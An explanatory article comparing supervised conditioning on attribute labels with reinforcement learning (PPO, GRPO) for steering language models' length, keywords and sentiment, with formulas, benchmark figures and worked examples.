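# Steering Language Models by Length, Keywords and Sentiment: Supervised Conditioning Compared with Reinforcement Learning

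## What does it mean to steer a language model by a linguistic attribute?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Steering it by a linguistic attribute means making it produce text with a measurable property chosen in advance, such as a length of fifty words, a cheerful tone or the presence of the words "harbour" and "frost". Researchers call this field controllable text generation. The two main ways to train a model for it are to show it existing texts labelled with their properties, or to let it write, measure the results and reinforce the attempts that come close to the target.

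### How a language model learns to write

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts over. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, build their survey of the field on it:

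p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the text y, and the vertical bar means "given".

A new model's probabilities are close to random. Developers improve them by training the model on a huge amount of text. At each position, they compare the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, then adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token a little more probable. This is supervised learning, or learning from examples that include the right answer, which here is the next token in the text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. For example, fine-tuning a model on recipes makes it more likely to write recipes.

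In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes a text, and a program or a person gives that text a numerical score, called the reward. This means that training doesn't require correct answers for the model to imitate. The training procedure makes the tokens of high-scoring texts more probable and those of low-scoring texts less probable, then repeats the process with new texts.

Suppose a shop wants product descriptions of a given length. In supervised conditioning, a developer counts the words in each of the shop's existing descriptions and trains the model to predict each text given its count. In reinforcement learning, the developer requests fifty words, counts the words the model writes, and gives a higher reward the closer the count is to fifty. The model then trains almost entirely on its own writing, which supervised conditioning never uses.

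### Word count, keywords and sentiment

An attribute is a function that takes a text and returns a value. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, call this function a "readout map" and give the example of Python's length function, which returns the number of characters in a string. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, rescale several such functions to run from 0 to 1, so that each text is a point in a space whose axes are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

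Word count is a whole number computed by a fixed rule, and a rule of this kind is called an attribute extractor. The rule needs a convention for what counts as a word. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at white space, so "well-known" is one word, and so is a stray bullet mark. A different convention can give a different count, but two people who apply the same convention to the same text will get the same count.

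An extractor can also check for required keywords, returning either a yes or no for each keyword or the number of times it occurs. Zhan and colleagues require each keyword to appear exactly once as a whole word, ignoring capitals, so "harbours" would not satisfy a request for "harbour". The check is exact, but a model can pass it by putting the word in a sentence where it makes no sense.

Sentiment, unlike length or keywords, cannot be checked with a rule. To decide whether "I laughed all the way to the dentist" is cheerful, researchers have to ask people or train an attribute classifier, a second model that estimates sentiment from examples that people have labelled. These estimates can be wrong. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, point out that researchers often train sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then apply them to text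 that reads like chat or news. Large language models used as judges also make mistakes. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, compared their judge model with human labels on 305 cases, mostly about whether a passage had the requested content, and it reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would be full agreement. People disagree with each other too. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), annotators who decided whether responses had followed instructions of many kinds reached a first-round kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

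Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish hard control, over things like structure and vocabulary, from soft control, over things like sentiment and style. They use the word "attribute" only for the soft kind, whereas Chang and colleagues also use it for text length. The wider use is more convenient for comparing both kinds of control.

The distinction between extractor and classifier matters because an experiment uses the measurement more than once. The measurement supplies the labels in supervised conditioning and the reward in reinforcement learning, and it usually grades the finished model as well. A word counter does all of this without error. A sentiment classifier that treats exclamation marks as signs of joy will mislabel the training texts or reward exclamation marks, and may then give the resulting model a high score for using them. Chang and colleagues restricted their first study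 to rule-based measures because, with a learned measure, steering might appear to fail when the measure itself was at fault. For the same reason, a result about length does not necessarily carry over to sentiment.

### The task and its two demands

Let x be the input (a question, an opening line, a text to rewrite), a the requested value of the attribute, and y the text that the model writes. The task is to draw y from the distribution p(y | x, a), which breaks up into next-token predictions as before:

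p(y | x, a) = p(y₁ | x, a) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, a) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, a)

The request a affects the model's prediction of every token. If f is the function that measures the attribute, the control error for an output y is the gap between f(y) and a. For example, if the request is for 50 words and the output has 53, the control error is three words. For sentiment, any reported control error is an estimate.

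Users want well-written text as well as a low control error. The word "good" repeated fifty times is fifty words long, and a crude classifier would rate it very positive. Liang and colleagues list fluency, helpfulness and diversity as the qualities that should survive the control. Their example of failure is a gardening tip that reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical. The distribution p(y | x, a) covers both demands if it represents the texts that a competent writer would produce for input x with the value a. Fifty repetitions of "good" are very improbable under that distribution. In practice, this condition is easy to neglect because attribute accuracy is often much easier to measure than quality.

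### Why not simply ask?

A user can steer a chat model by prompting it with a request such as "write 50 cheerful words". Prompting needs no labels, reward or training run, so a trained method is worth using only if it steers the model better than a prompt does.

In 2024, Ashok and Póczos compared plain prompting with several methods that adjust a model's token probabilities as it writes, without changing the model itself. They used open, instruction-tuned models of about seven billion parameters. For sentiment, three paid annotators scored each of fifty continuations per method from 1 to 10. A plain request to the Mistral model for positive sentiment scored 8.11, and one of the study's authors writing by hand scored 8.04. Two well-known methods of adjusting token probabilities, FUDGE and NeuroLogic, scored 7.49 and 7.53 on the same model. The human baseline came from only one person, but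 coarse sentiment control looked close to solved for a model that is tiny by present standards.

The same model struggled to produce exact counts. On one set of prompts, it produced between one and ten words 78% of the time, but exactly five words only 12% of the time and exactly ten words 14%. It failed every request for exactly two verbs. The wording may explain some of these failures, because the template asked for a number of words "between" a lower and an upper bound, which is an odd way to request an exact number. The study also leaves the main question open because it tested only one trained method, on sentiment alone, and dropped it after poor results. Its comparison shows that prompting worked better than intervening during generation, but provides little evidence about training.

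In January 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested which values of an attribute a user can get a model to produce at all. They started conversations from unrelated openings and requested a story with a given formality from 0 to 100%. They then scored the answer with a formality classifier, told the model its score and let it try again, for up to five turns. They counted a level of formality as controllable if at least 90% of the openings could lead to it under some request. With no examples in the prompt, none of three models with three or four billion parameters covered the whole scale. With five examples, two of them did, and the better one, Qwen3-4B, typically landed within 9 percentage points of the requested formality.

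The definition is generous because a level counts even if the model produced it in response to a request for a different level. Accuracy was often much worse than coverage. With no examples and a single attempt, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for values picked at random. Feedback helped less than one would expect, and models often overshot. In one conversation, the model was asked for 96.31% formality, and its first answer scored 99.72%. It was given its previous score before each of the next three answers, but these still scored between 99.62% and 99.64%, so the feedback barely reduced the small gap.

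Success on one attribute also did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the full range of formality but only 7% of the range of average word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences like the one about the quick brown fox. A few lines of code can compute average word length exactly, so an attribute that is easy to measure can still be hard for a model to produce.

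These are small models, and larger and newer ones do better. Zhan and colleagues queried thirteen models in June 2026 with a hundred short questions, each to be answered in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82.3% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, 62.7%. (A model that can draft and count before it answers would presumably do better.) The average over eleven models was 49.5%. For six of them the study also covers a looser length request and a keyword request:

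| Model | Exact word count | 8 to 12 words | Keyword exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 100.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.3% | 97.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.7% | 97.0% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 36.3% | 92.0% | 73.7% |
| Mistral Small | 24.7% | 76.7% | 62.3% |

The strict pass rate makes the models look worse than they are for most purposes. Across the eleven models, the average miss was 0.71 words, so an answer that fails is typically off by a word or two. An error that small matters if the text has to fit a form field, but not if it just has to be short.

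How well a model follows a prompt for an attribute also depends partly on the wording, which is harder to excuse. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" asks for the same thing as "Answer using exactly N words", and human readers nearly always took it that way. Yet the first wording lowered the average from 49.5% to 28.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 80.7% to 24.0% when the request read "Use no word count except N".

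When *BeLLMan* (2025) requested summaries of 100 to 1,000 words, larger models kept closer to the requested length, and adding the word "exactly" helped noticeably. But in *LongWeave* (2025), where the targets ran up to 8,000 tokens, most models missed, and by more as the target grew. One reasoning model with 32 billion parameters averaged 874 tokens when asked for 1,000 and 1,585 when asked for 8,000. Goldstein and colleagues found a related weakness in 17 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The strongest models satisfied nearly all constraints on a single section of a document, such as using "tournament" at least three times, but none scored above 0.85 on constraints that applied to the whole response, as a target for length or overall sentiment would.

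Steering one attribute can also change others that nobody asked to change. Chang and colleagues had models up to GPT-4.1 rewrite texts to be, for instance, slightly more formal or much shorter, and measured all four of their attributes before and after. On a scale from 0 (no unrequested change) to 1 (only unrequested change), the best model had a median of 0.718. Rephrasing the prompt did not fix the problem, even with an explicit instruction to leave everything else alone. Generating many rewrites and keeping the one nearest the target worked much better, but it spent computation on every discarded rewrite.

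That method is a serious alternative to training whenever an extractor exists. With a word counter, a developer can ask again until the count is right. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 12% of the time needs about eight on average, and one that succeeds 82% of the time needs little more than one. The case for training is strongest when retries are expensive, the model has to be small, the request combines several fine-grained values, or no trustworthy checker exists to select the right output. A fair test compares a prompted model with a trained one on the same requests. The work on LingGen, a system trained on attribute labels, makes this comparison with a prompted model of 70 billion parameters.

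Prompting itself depends on training. Chat models respond to "write 50 cheerful words" because developers trained them to follow instructions. Goldstein and colleagues recount that developers first did this with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human ratings. More recently, developers have trained models with rewards from the programs that benchmarks use to check word counts and keywords.

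## How does supervised training on attribute labels make a model steerable?

In supervised conditioning, a model trains on texts, each preceded by its measured attribute values. To steer the trained model, a user writes the desired values, and the model generates the text that follows.

### One sentence, from label to request

Suppose a restaurant review contains the sentence "The soup was warm and generous". A word counter returns 6. A short script picks one noun from the sentence as its keyword, in this case "soup". The label "positive" comes from a classifier or a human reader. The developer stores the result as a single training example:

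words=6, keyword=soup, sentiment=positive → The soup was warm and generous

The part before the arrow is the control code. The model reads the code but does not have to predict it. Training covers only the tokens of the sentence and the marker that ends it. The model gives each of these a probability, and the loss adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −log p(y₁ | x, a) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x, a) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x, a), with a = f(y)

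As before, y is the text, x is the input (empty here), a is the set of attribute values and f is the function that measures them. The loss is cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its sum over all the texts. This is the same loss as in ordinary language-model training, except that it includes a.

The model learns to follow the control code because the code makes the text easier to predict, even though no term in the loss rewards obedience. Without the code, "soup" is one of thousands of words that could follow "The", and a model might give it a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9 to the loss. With keyword=soup in the code, a probability of 0.3 is reasonable, and "soup" adds only 1.2. The sentiment label makes "warm" more likely than "cold". The word count makes the end marker predictable after "generous", if the model can track how many words of the text have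 passed. Using the code in these ways lowers the loss, so training reinforces it.

After training, a user can write words=8, keyword=bread, sentiment=negative, and the model samples tokens one at a time as usual. "The bread was stale and cost too much" would meet the request. The format is the same as in training, but the user now chooses the values, which were measured during training.

A label computed by an extractor is always true of its text, because the extractor also defines the attribute. In a dataset of requests and answers, an answer may not match its request. If an editor asks for fifty words and the writer delivers 53, the pair teaches the model that "fifty" can mean 53. Supervised conditioning labels the same text words=53, which makes it a correct example. Since every text is a correct example of its own label, the developer can use all of them. However, the label covers only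 the attribute, so the model also learns to imitate a badly written six-word sentence labeled words=6.

Sentiment labels from a classifier can be wrong. Even when the labels are correct, the trained model can miss the requested value if it has poorly learned how labels relate to text, or if few training texts had similar values.

### From headline lengths to control codes

Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, were the first to study length control in neural networks that read one text and write another. They trained a network on 3.6 million pairs of news sentences and headlines and gave it the length of each headline in bytes. One version received the length once, at the start. Another received the number of remaining bytes before it wrote each word. The labels controlled output length. For example, when the first version had to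 write a 30-byte headline about bird flu, its nine best candidates were 28 to 32 bytes long, while an ordinary network's ranged from 32 to 57.

For headlines of 50 and 75 bytes, the trained networks also tended to write better summaries than an ordinary network whose output the researchers forced to the right length. They had no advantage at 30 bytes. Kikuchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of such heavy compression, because a 30-byte headline was only about 15% as long as the test sentence it summarized, while the average in the training data was 30%.

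Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017), in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, put the label into the input text. They sorted summaries into ten length ranges and began each news article with a marker for its summary's range. They did the same for named people and places, which is close to keyword control. For each article, they marked a name that the real summary mentioned but an uncontrolled model had left out, because a marker for a name the model would include anyway adds little information. In a test on 100 articles, a requested name from the first three sentences appeared in 61% of summaries, against 15% without control. For names from anywhere in the article, the figures were 34% and 8%, so about two-thirds of these requests failed even though the training markers were always correct.

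How much a model relies on a label also depends on how accurate the label is. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) labelled 2.8 million sentences from film reviews with six properties each. They labelled length by counting words, and marked a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my". For sentiment, they applied the reviewer's star rating to every sentence of the review, so praise for the music in a scathing review was labelled "negative". They name this as a possible cause of their model's failures.

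Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token (lower is better), was 24.4 without labels and 23.3 with them. Swapping the personal label for its opposite raised perplexity to 27.5, but swapping positive for negative sentiment raised it only to 24.3. The model had evidently learned to rely much more on the personal label than on the sentiment label. Errors in the sentiment labels may explain this, though pronouns are also easier to predict than sentiment.

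The generated sentences show the same pattern. Every sentence requested in a personal voice contained one of the two pronouns, and at most 2.6% missed the requested length range by more than two words. Human judges who saw a "positive" and a "negative" sentence side by side correctly told them apart 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same study tested whether a model can combine attributes it has never seen together. Ficler and Goldberg removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model and requested that combination. All of the results were personal and 82% were about the plot, compared with 98% when the model had seen such sentences in training. This suggests that the model had learned the two attributes at least partly separately, which matters because no dataset contains every combination a user might want.

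Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, scaled the method up and called the labels control codes. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text, with a code at the start of every sequence. Measuring so much text would have been laborious, so they took the codes from information that came with it, such as the web address, the Reddit forum or the star rating of a product review. The model praised a hair product when given the code for a five-star review and complained about a flimsy phone case when given the code for one star. Keskar and colleagues illustrate this control with samples but do not measure how often it works.

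Researchers still train models on attribute labels. *Taming CATS* (2026) fine-tunes instruction-tuned models to simplify text, using a control token that gives the target reading grade, such as 4.8. *Steerable by Design* (2026) returns to conditioning during initial training, with models of 400 million and 3 billion parameters. It labels each stretch of text by running it through another language model and recording which internal features become active.

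An extractor can produce a false label if it measures something other than the text being labelled. In *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control*, Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) wanted models to imitate individual authors. They averaged each author's attributes over all of that author's texts and put those averages before each text, so a short review by an author who usually writes long ones is labelled as long. They also sorted the values of each attribute into ten ranges, as Fan and colleagues did with length. Ranges are easier to learn, but a user who wants 34 words can only request the range that includes 34.

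### LingGen: forty attributes as exact numbers

The system in *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024; revised January 2026) accepts up to forty attributes as real numbers instead of ranges. Fixed programs compute all of these attributes, which include the number of words, sentences and nouns, the share of distinct words, the number of dependent clauses, and the sum of the ages at which people typically learn the text's words. The attributes do not include sentiment or a keyword of the user's choice, so LingGen's results are direct evidence about length but not about the other two.

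The underlying language model, OPT-350M, is small, with 350 million parameters. The training data are 6.8 million texts of at most 100 tokens. For each text, the programs measure the forty values, then subtract each attribute's training-set average and divide by its standard deviation. A value of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above average for any attribute.

A small network, the attribute encoder, combines these numbers into a single vector (a list of numbers) that the language model can use. It first converts each value into its own vector and adds a second vector that identifies the attribute, so that 1.5 for sentence count is represented differently from 1.5 for word count. Two transformer layers then adjust each vector based on the others. Finally, the encoder merges the vectors by keeping the largest entry at each position, and resizes the result to fit the language model.

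The language model also represents each token as a vector. LingGen adds the attribute vector to only one of these, the vector for the marker that opens each text. All later tokens can draw on that marker through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. Adding the attribute vector to every token instead made the output much worse. Perplexity, as measured by a separate model, rose from 16.3 to 733.8, and the control error roughly quadrupled.

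Few users want to fix forty properties at once, so the model must also work with three or with one. During training, the program therefore hides a random share m of the attributes for each text. It draws m from this distribution, with b = 5:

p(m) = b / (1 − 2⁻ᵇ) × 1 / (1 + m)ᵇ⁺¹, for m between 0 and 1

About three quarters of the draws hide less than 30% of the attributes, and about a tenth hide more than half, so the model mostly trains on nearly complete sets and occasionally on sparse ones. The loss is the plain cross-entropy from the soup example. Elgaar and Amiri say it also limits the build-up of errors during generation.

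Elgaar and Amiri tested the system on texts the model had not seen. They measured each text's attributes, picked some of them at random, asked the model for text with those values, and measured the same attributes in its output. The scores are mean squared errors between the requested and measured values, in the rescaled units. PTG is Alhafni and colleagues' method, which Elgaar and Amiri rebuilt on the same small model.

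| Attributes requested | LingGen | PTG | Llama 3.1-70B, prompted | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 2.11 | 4.22 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 3.22 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 2.29 | 2.63 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 3.11 | 2.03 |
| Average | 1.08 | 1.71 | 3.11 | 2.00 |

The uncontrolled model's error of 2.00 is what we would expect by chance, because the squared difference between two texts drawn independently from a population with a variance of 1 averages 2. A text that was exactly average in every attribute would score about 1, so an error of 1.08 is less impressive than it looks beside 2.00. Rare attributes are a likely reason the error is this high. Most texts mention no law by name, for instance, so a single unwanted mention counts as a miss of many standard deviations.

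LingGen missed the requested word count by 1.76 words on average, compared with 10.43 for the prompted Llama and 14.08 for the uncontrolled model. Training greatly improved length control, even though LingGen has one two-hundredth of Llama's parameters.

LingGen's error falls when it has to satisfy more requests, probably because all the values come from one real text. This guarantees that they are compatible, and each helps predict the others. For example, the number of characters narrows down the number of words. If a user makes up forty values, some may conflict.

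The table also shows that PTG's error is a third lower than LingGen's when all forty attributes are requested. LingGen has the lower average error because PTG does little better than chance when it receives ten values or fewer, presumably because it trained only on complete sets. PTG is therefore the better choice for anyone who always specifies all forty attributes. Elgaar and Amiri also trained LingGen without hiding any attributes, which gave an error of 1.01, compared with 0.90 with masking. Since 0.90 is LingGen's error with all forty requested, this comparison probably does not test the small subsets for which they designed the masking.

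Llama did worse on the average score than no control at all, though not on word count. This must be partly because LingGen had trained on texts like those that supplied the targets, whereas a chat model has its own style. In one example, Llama was asked for 11 uncommon words and wrote 30, in a passage that began "The intricate complexities of modern society". Llama 3.1 is also a 2024 model, and it worked from a single written instruction. The newer chat models that Zhan and colleagues tested came much closer to exact word counts, though in very short answers and with no other attribute to satisfy. The LingGen experiment supports training over prompting for controlling many fine-grained values at once, but it doesn't show how large the gap is today.

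Controlling one attribute can make a model less accurate on another. Elgaar and Amiri generated 16,000 texts with twenty random attributes each and compared the error on one attribute with and without control of a second. Fixing the number of sentences made the words per sentence more accurate but the number of dependent clauses less accurate. Fixing the share of distinct words made the total word count and the reading level less accurate, which makes sense because longer texts have to repeat words. The published effects are relative to the strongest one for each attribute, so readers can identify which attributes conflict but not how much accuracy is lost.

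Two raters gave LingGen's texts 4.60 out of 5 for fluency, ahead of PTG at 4.20. They rated only forty texts per system, agreed with each other only modestly, and did not rate Llama. They were also told to ignore the quality of the content, so the scores do not reflect LingGen's problems there. The model receives no topic, and one of its samples announces a new version of "the Sonic" and ends with the footer of a blog post. All of these results concern texts of up to 100 tokens, and Elgaar and Amiri warn that control may drift in longer ones.

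### SteerLM: labels from a trained predictor

LingGen avoids false labels by leaving out every attribute that takes judgement to measure. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses those attributes. It presents its four-step method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains on a reward that stands in for human preferences.

1. Train a predictor. In the Open Assistant dataset, people had rated the answers in 48,800 conversations. Dong and colleagues kept seven attributes, among them quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. A language model then learned to read a prompt x and an answer y and to write out the ratings v, with the loss −Σ log p(vₜ | x, y, v₁, …, vₜ₋₁).
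2. Let the predictor label the data. It rated 348,600 further conversations from a dataset without such ratings, and it also re-rated Open Assistant. Human raters misread instructions and differ in strictness, and a single predictor should even this out.
3. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the labelled answers. The loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is the loss from the soup example with predicted ratings in place of measured values.
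4. Let this model answer the training prompts with a control code that requests a quality of 9, have the predictor rate the answers, and train the model on them once more.

The fourth step labels each answer with the rating the predictor gave it, not the rating specified in the code. If the code specifies a quality of 9 and the predictor rates the answer 6, the answer becomes a training example of quality 6. Even a failed attempt is therefore correctly labelled, to the extent that the predictor is accurate. In this step the model learns from its own writing, which never happens in ordinary supervised conditioning. SteerLM 2.0 later takes this idea further.

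GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 80 questions with ChatGPT-3.5's and scored every answer out of 10. SteerLM, with a 43-billion-parameter base model, scored 655.75 out of 800, while a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF scored 612.75.

This is not a controlled comparison of supervised conditioning with reinforcement learning, because the base models differ in size and pretraining text, and SteerLM's fine-tuning used additional conversations. The same LLaMA model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored 610, so RLHF had added less than three points. SteerLM's higher score is therefore little evidence that it would beat RLHF that works well. SteerLM's answers were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,219, and GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher. Human judges compared SteerLM only with ChatGPT-3.5 and one other model. They preferred SteerLM, but the uncertainty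 ranges of the three ratings overlap widely.

Dong and colleagues provide better evidence about the labels themselves, because they also trained the same 43-billion-parameter base model in stages:

| Training, each row adding to the one above | Score | Share of ChatGPT-3.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| All Open Assistant answers, no labels | 528.50 | 79.7% |
| Human ratings as labels | 619.50 | 96.2% |
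| Fine-tuning on the 3,400 best-rated answers | 634.75 | 98.1% |
| The predictor's ratings as labels | 649.75 | 102.7% |
| Further datasets | 646.00 | 103.7% |
| The model's own rated answers | 655.75 | 104.2% |

By far the largest gain, 91 points, comes from adding labels to otherwise identical data. However, the unlabelled baseline is weak because it imitates good and bad answers alike, and users can't ask it for only the good ones. A developer without labels would normally discard the bad answers first. Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model whose developers did this with the same dataset, scored 646.25. The predictor's labels beat the human ones by 15 points, which fits the idea that the predictor smooths out noise. The last two rows are harder to interpret because ChatGPT-3.5's own score varied between 623.25 and 663.50 depending on which model's answers were shown alongside its own,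 so differences of a few points mean little.

A high score for quality 9 shows that the model can write good answers, but not that a user can turn an attribute up and down. Dong and colleagues offer much less evidence of this kind of control. They gave the model 100 provocative prompts with the toxicity value at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and an independent toxicity classifier gave the answers average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The scores rose with the setting, but by only 0.04 across the whole range. For humour, they report two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it did not know any.

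## How does reinforcement learning against an attribute classifier work?

Reinforcement learning, in which the policy trains on its own scored texts, repeats this loop many times:

1. The policy writes one or more texts for a prompt.
2. A word counter, a classifier or some other measure gives each text a reward.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward. The result is the text's advantage, which is positive if the text beat the baseline.
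4. The program adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of texts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of texts with a negative advantage less probable. A KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from.
5. The updated policy writes new texts.

This is on-policy learning, because the texts come from the model in training and change as it changes.

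### Learning from a score that has no slope

The loop tries to maximise the average reward minus the penalty. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, write this objective as

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, π for the policy, ρ for the reference model and R for the reward. E is the average over prompts x and the texts y that the policy generates for them. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty.

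Supervised training can calculate directly how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. A word counter offers nothing similar. The policy either draws the end marker after the hundredth word or doesn't, and the count jumps from one whole number to another. The policy gradient avoids this problem by changing the probability of each text instead of the text itself. For one sampled text, and leaving out the penalty, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

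∇J ≈ (R(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇, the gradient, gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest, and b(x) is the baseline. The first factor is the advantage. The second is the direction that makes the text more probable, which is the same direction supervised training on that text would take. One step of this method, known as REINFORCE, is therefore a step of supervised training on the policy's own text, larger if the text was much better than the baseline and reversed if it was worse.

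Without a baseline, rewards between 0 and 1 would make every sampled text more likely, even the bad ones, though higher-reward texts would get a larger increase. Over enough samples, training would still favour the better texts, but each update would be much noisier.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Generating text is slow, so developers would like to use each batch for several updates. With the plain policy gradient this often causes destructively large changes, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their method, PPO, compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that wrote the text. It then maximises

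min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing, so the incentive stops there. For a negative advantage it stops at 0.08. If an earlier update moved the token in the wrong direction, the limit doesn't apply and training can undo the mistake.

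Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots and scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Repeated updates averaged −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it. The tests did not include language models, but PPO, the method that uses this clipping, became the usual choice for training them on human preferences.

For its baseline, PPO normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. This network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, does without it. The policy writes a group of texts for the same prompt, and each text's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

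Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping the value model saves memory, but that GRPO usually needs many more texts per prompt because its baseline comes only from the group of texts sampled for that prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 texts per prompt.

### One GRPO step with a word counter

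Suppose the prompt asks for a product description of 100 words. The reward is 1 minus the relative deviation from the target, so a text that is 10% too short or too long gets 0.9. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) use this reward in *LARFT*, a method for length control, and never let it fall below 0. The policy writes four texts:

| Words | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
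| 90 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| 120 | 0.8 | −0.025 | −0.17 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.175 | 1.18 |
| 60 | 0.6 | −0.225 | −1.52 |

The average reward is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 0.148. Training makes the 100-word text much more probable and the 90-word text somewhat more probable. It lowers the probability of the 60-word text the most and barely changes that of the 120-word text.

A text's advantage also depends on the other texts in its group. If the other three texts had 60, 50 and 40 words, the 120-word text would be the closest to the target length, and its advantage would be 1.52 instead of −0.17. Training would then reinforce a text that misses the target by 20 words, which is reasonable for a policy that usually misses by more.

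If all four rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from them. That is fine when every text meets a 100-word target, but it is a problem when the target is five words and every answer has ten or more, because all the rewards are then 0. The policy must sometimes come close to the target before training can reinforce anything, which is one reason to start from a model that already writes well and roughly follows requests.

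The original form of GRPO also divides each text's contribution to the training update by the number of tokens in that text. If the target is 100 words, texts of 50 and 150 words get the same reward because they miss it equally, but each token in the longer text has about a third as much influence on the update. Training therefore discourages overlong texts less strongly per token than texts that are too short.

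### One score for the whole text

In the example, every token of the 100-word text has an advantage of 1.18, so the end marker, which determined the length, gets the same credit as the word "soup". Every token of the 60-word text has an advantage of −1.52, even if its first three sentences were excellent. A single score doesn't show which tokens produced it, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

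Training still works because it averages over many texts. "Soup" appears in texts that are too long, too short and exactly right, so the updates to its probability mostly cancel. Ending the text after about a hundred words is repeatedly rewarded, so its probability rises. The policy needs many samples to distinguish the two. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter outputs. A product description is short by the standards of that survey, which covers mathematical solutions that can exceed 30,000 tokens.

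The words that determine sentiment are spread through the text. If a classifier gives "The room was lovely, the staff were kind and the breakfast was inedible" a low score for cheerfulness, GRPO makes "lovely" and "kind" less probable along with "inedible". PPO's value model can in principle identify which word lowered the score. If it predicts a reward of 0.7 just before "inedible" and 0.3 just after, that word gets most of the penalty. But the reward usually arrives only at the last token, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that this makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. Other methods, such as TOLE, give each token its own reward.

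### Replacing the counter with a classifier

Suppose the shop instead wants cheerful descriptions, and a sentiment classifier gives the same four texts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6. The advantages and the update are the same as before. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a score is right, so if the text that scored 1.0 is sarcastic, training reinforces the sarcasm as strongly as it reinforced the exact word count.

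The shape of the reward usually changes too. The word-count reward peaks at 100 words and falls on both sides. In an example from the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, the reward is the classifier's logit, or raw output, for the positive class. The sentence "this movie was really good!!" gets 2.56, and replacing "good" with "bad" lowers that to −2.73. A logit has no fixed maximum, so making a clearly positive text even more positive can always raise the reward. A developer who wants mild cheerfulness has to reward closeness to a chosen score instead.

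### What the KL penalty does

Without some restraint, training the policy to raise its score can make its output stop resembling ordinary language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model on a sentiment classifier's logit with no penalty, and its continuations of a love story included "Love this ride instantly tightly".

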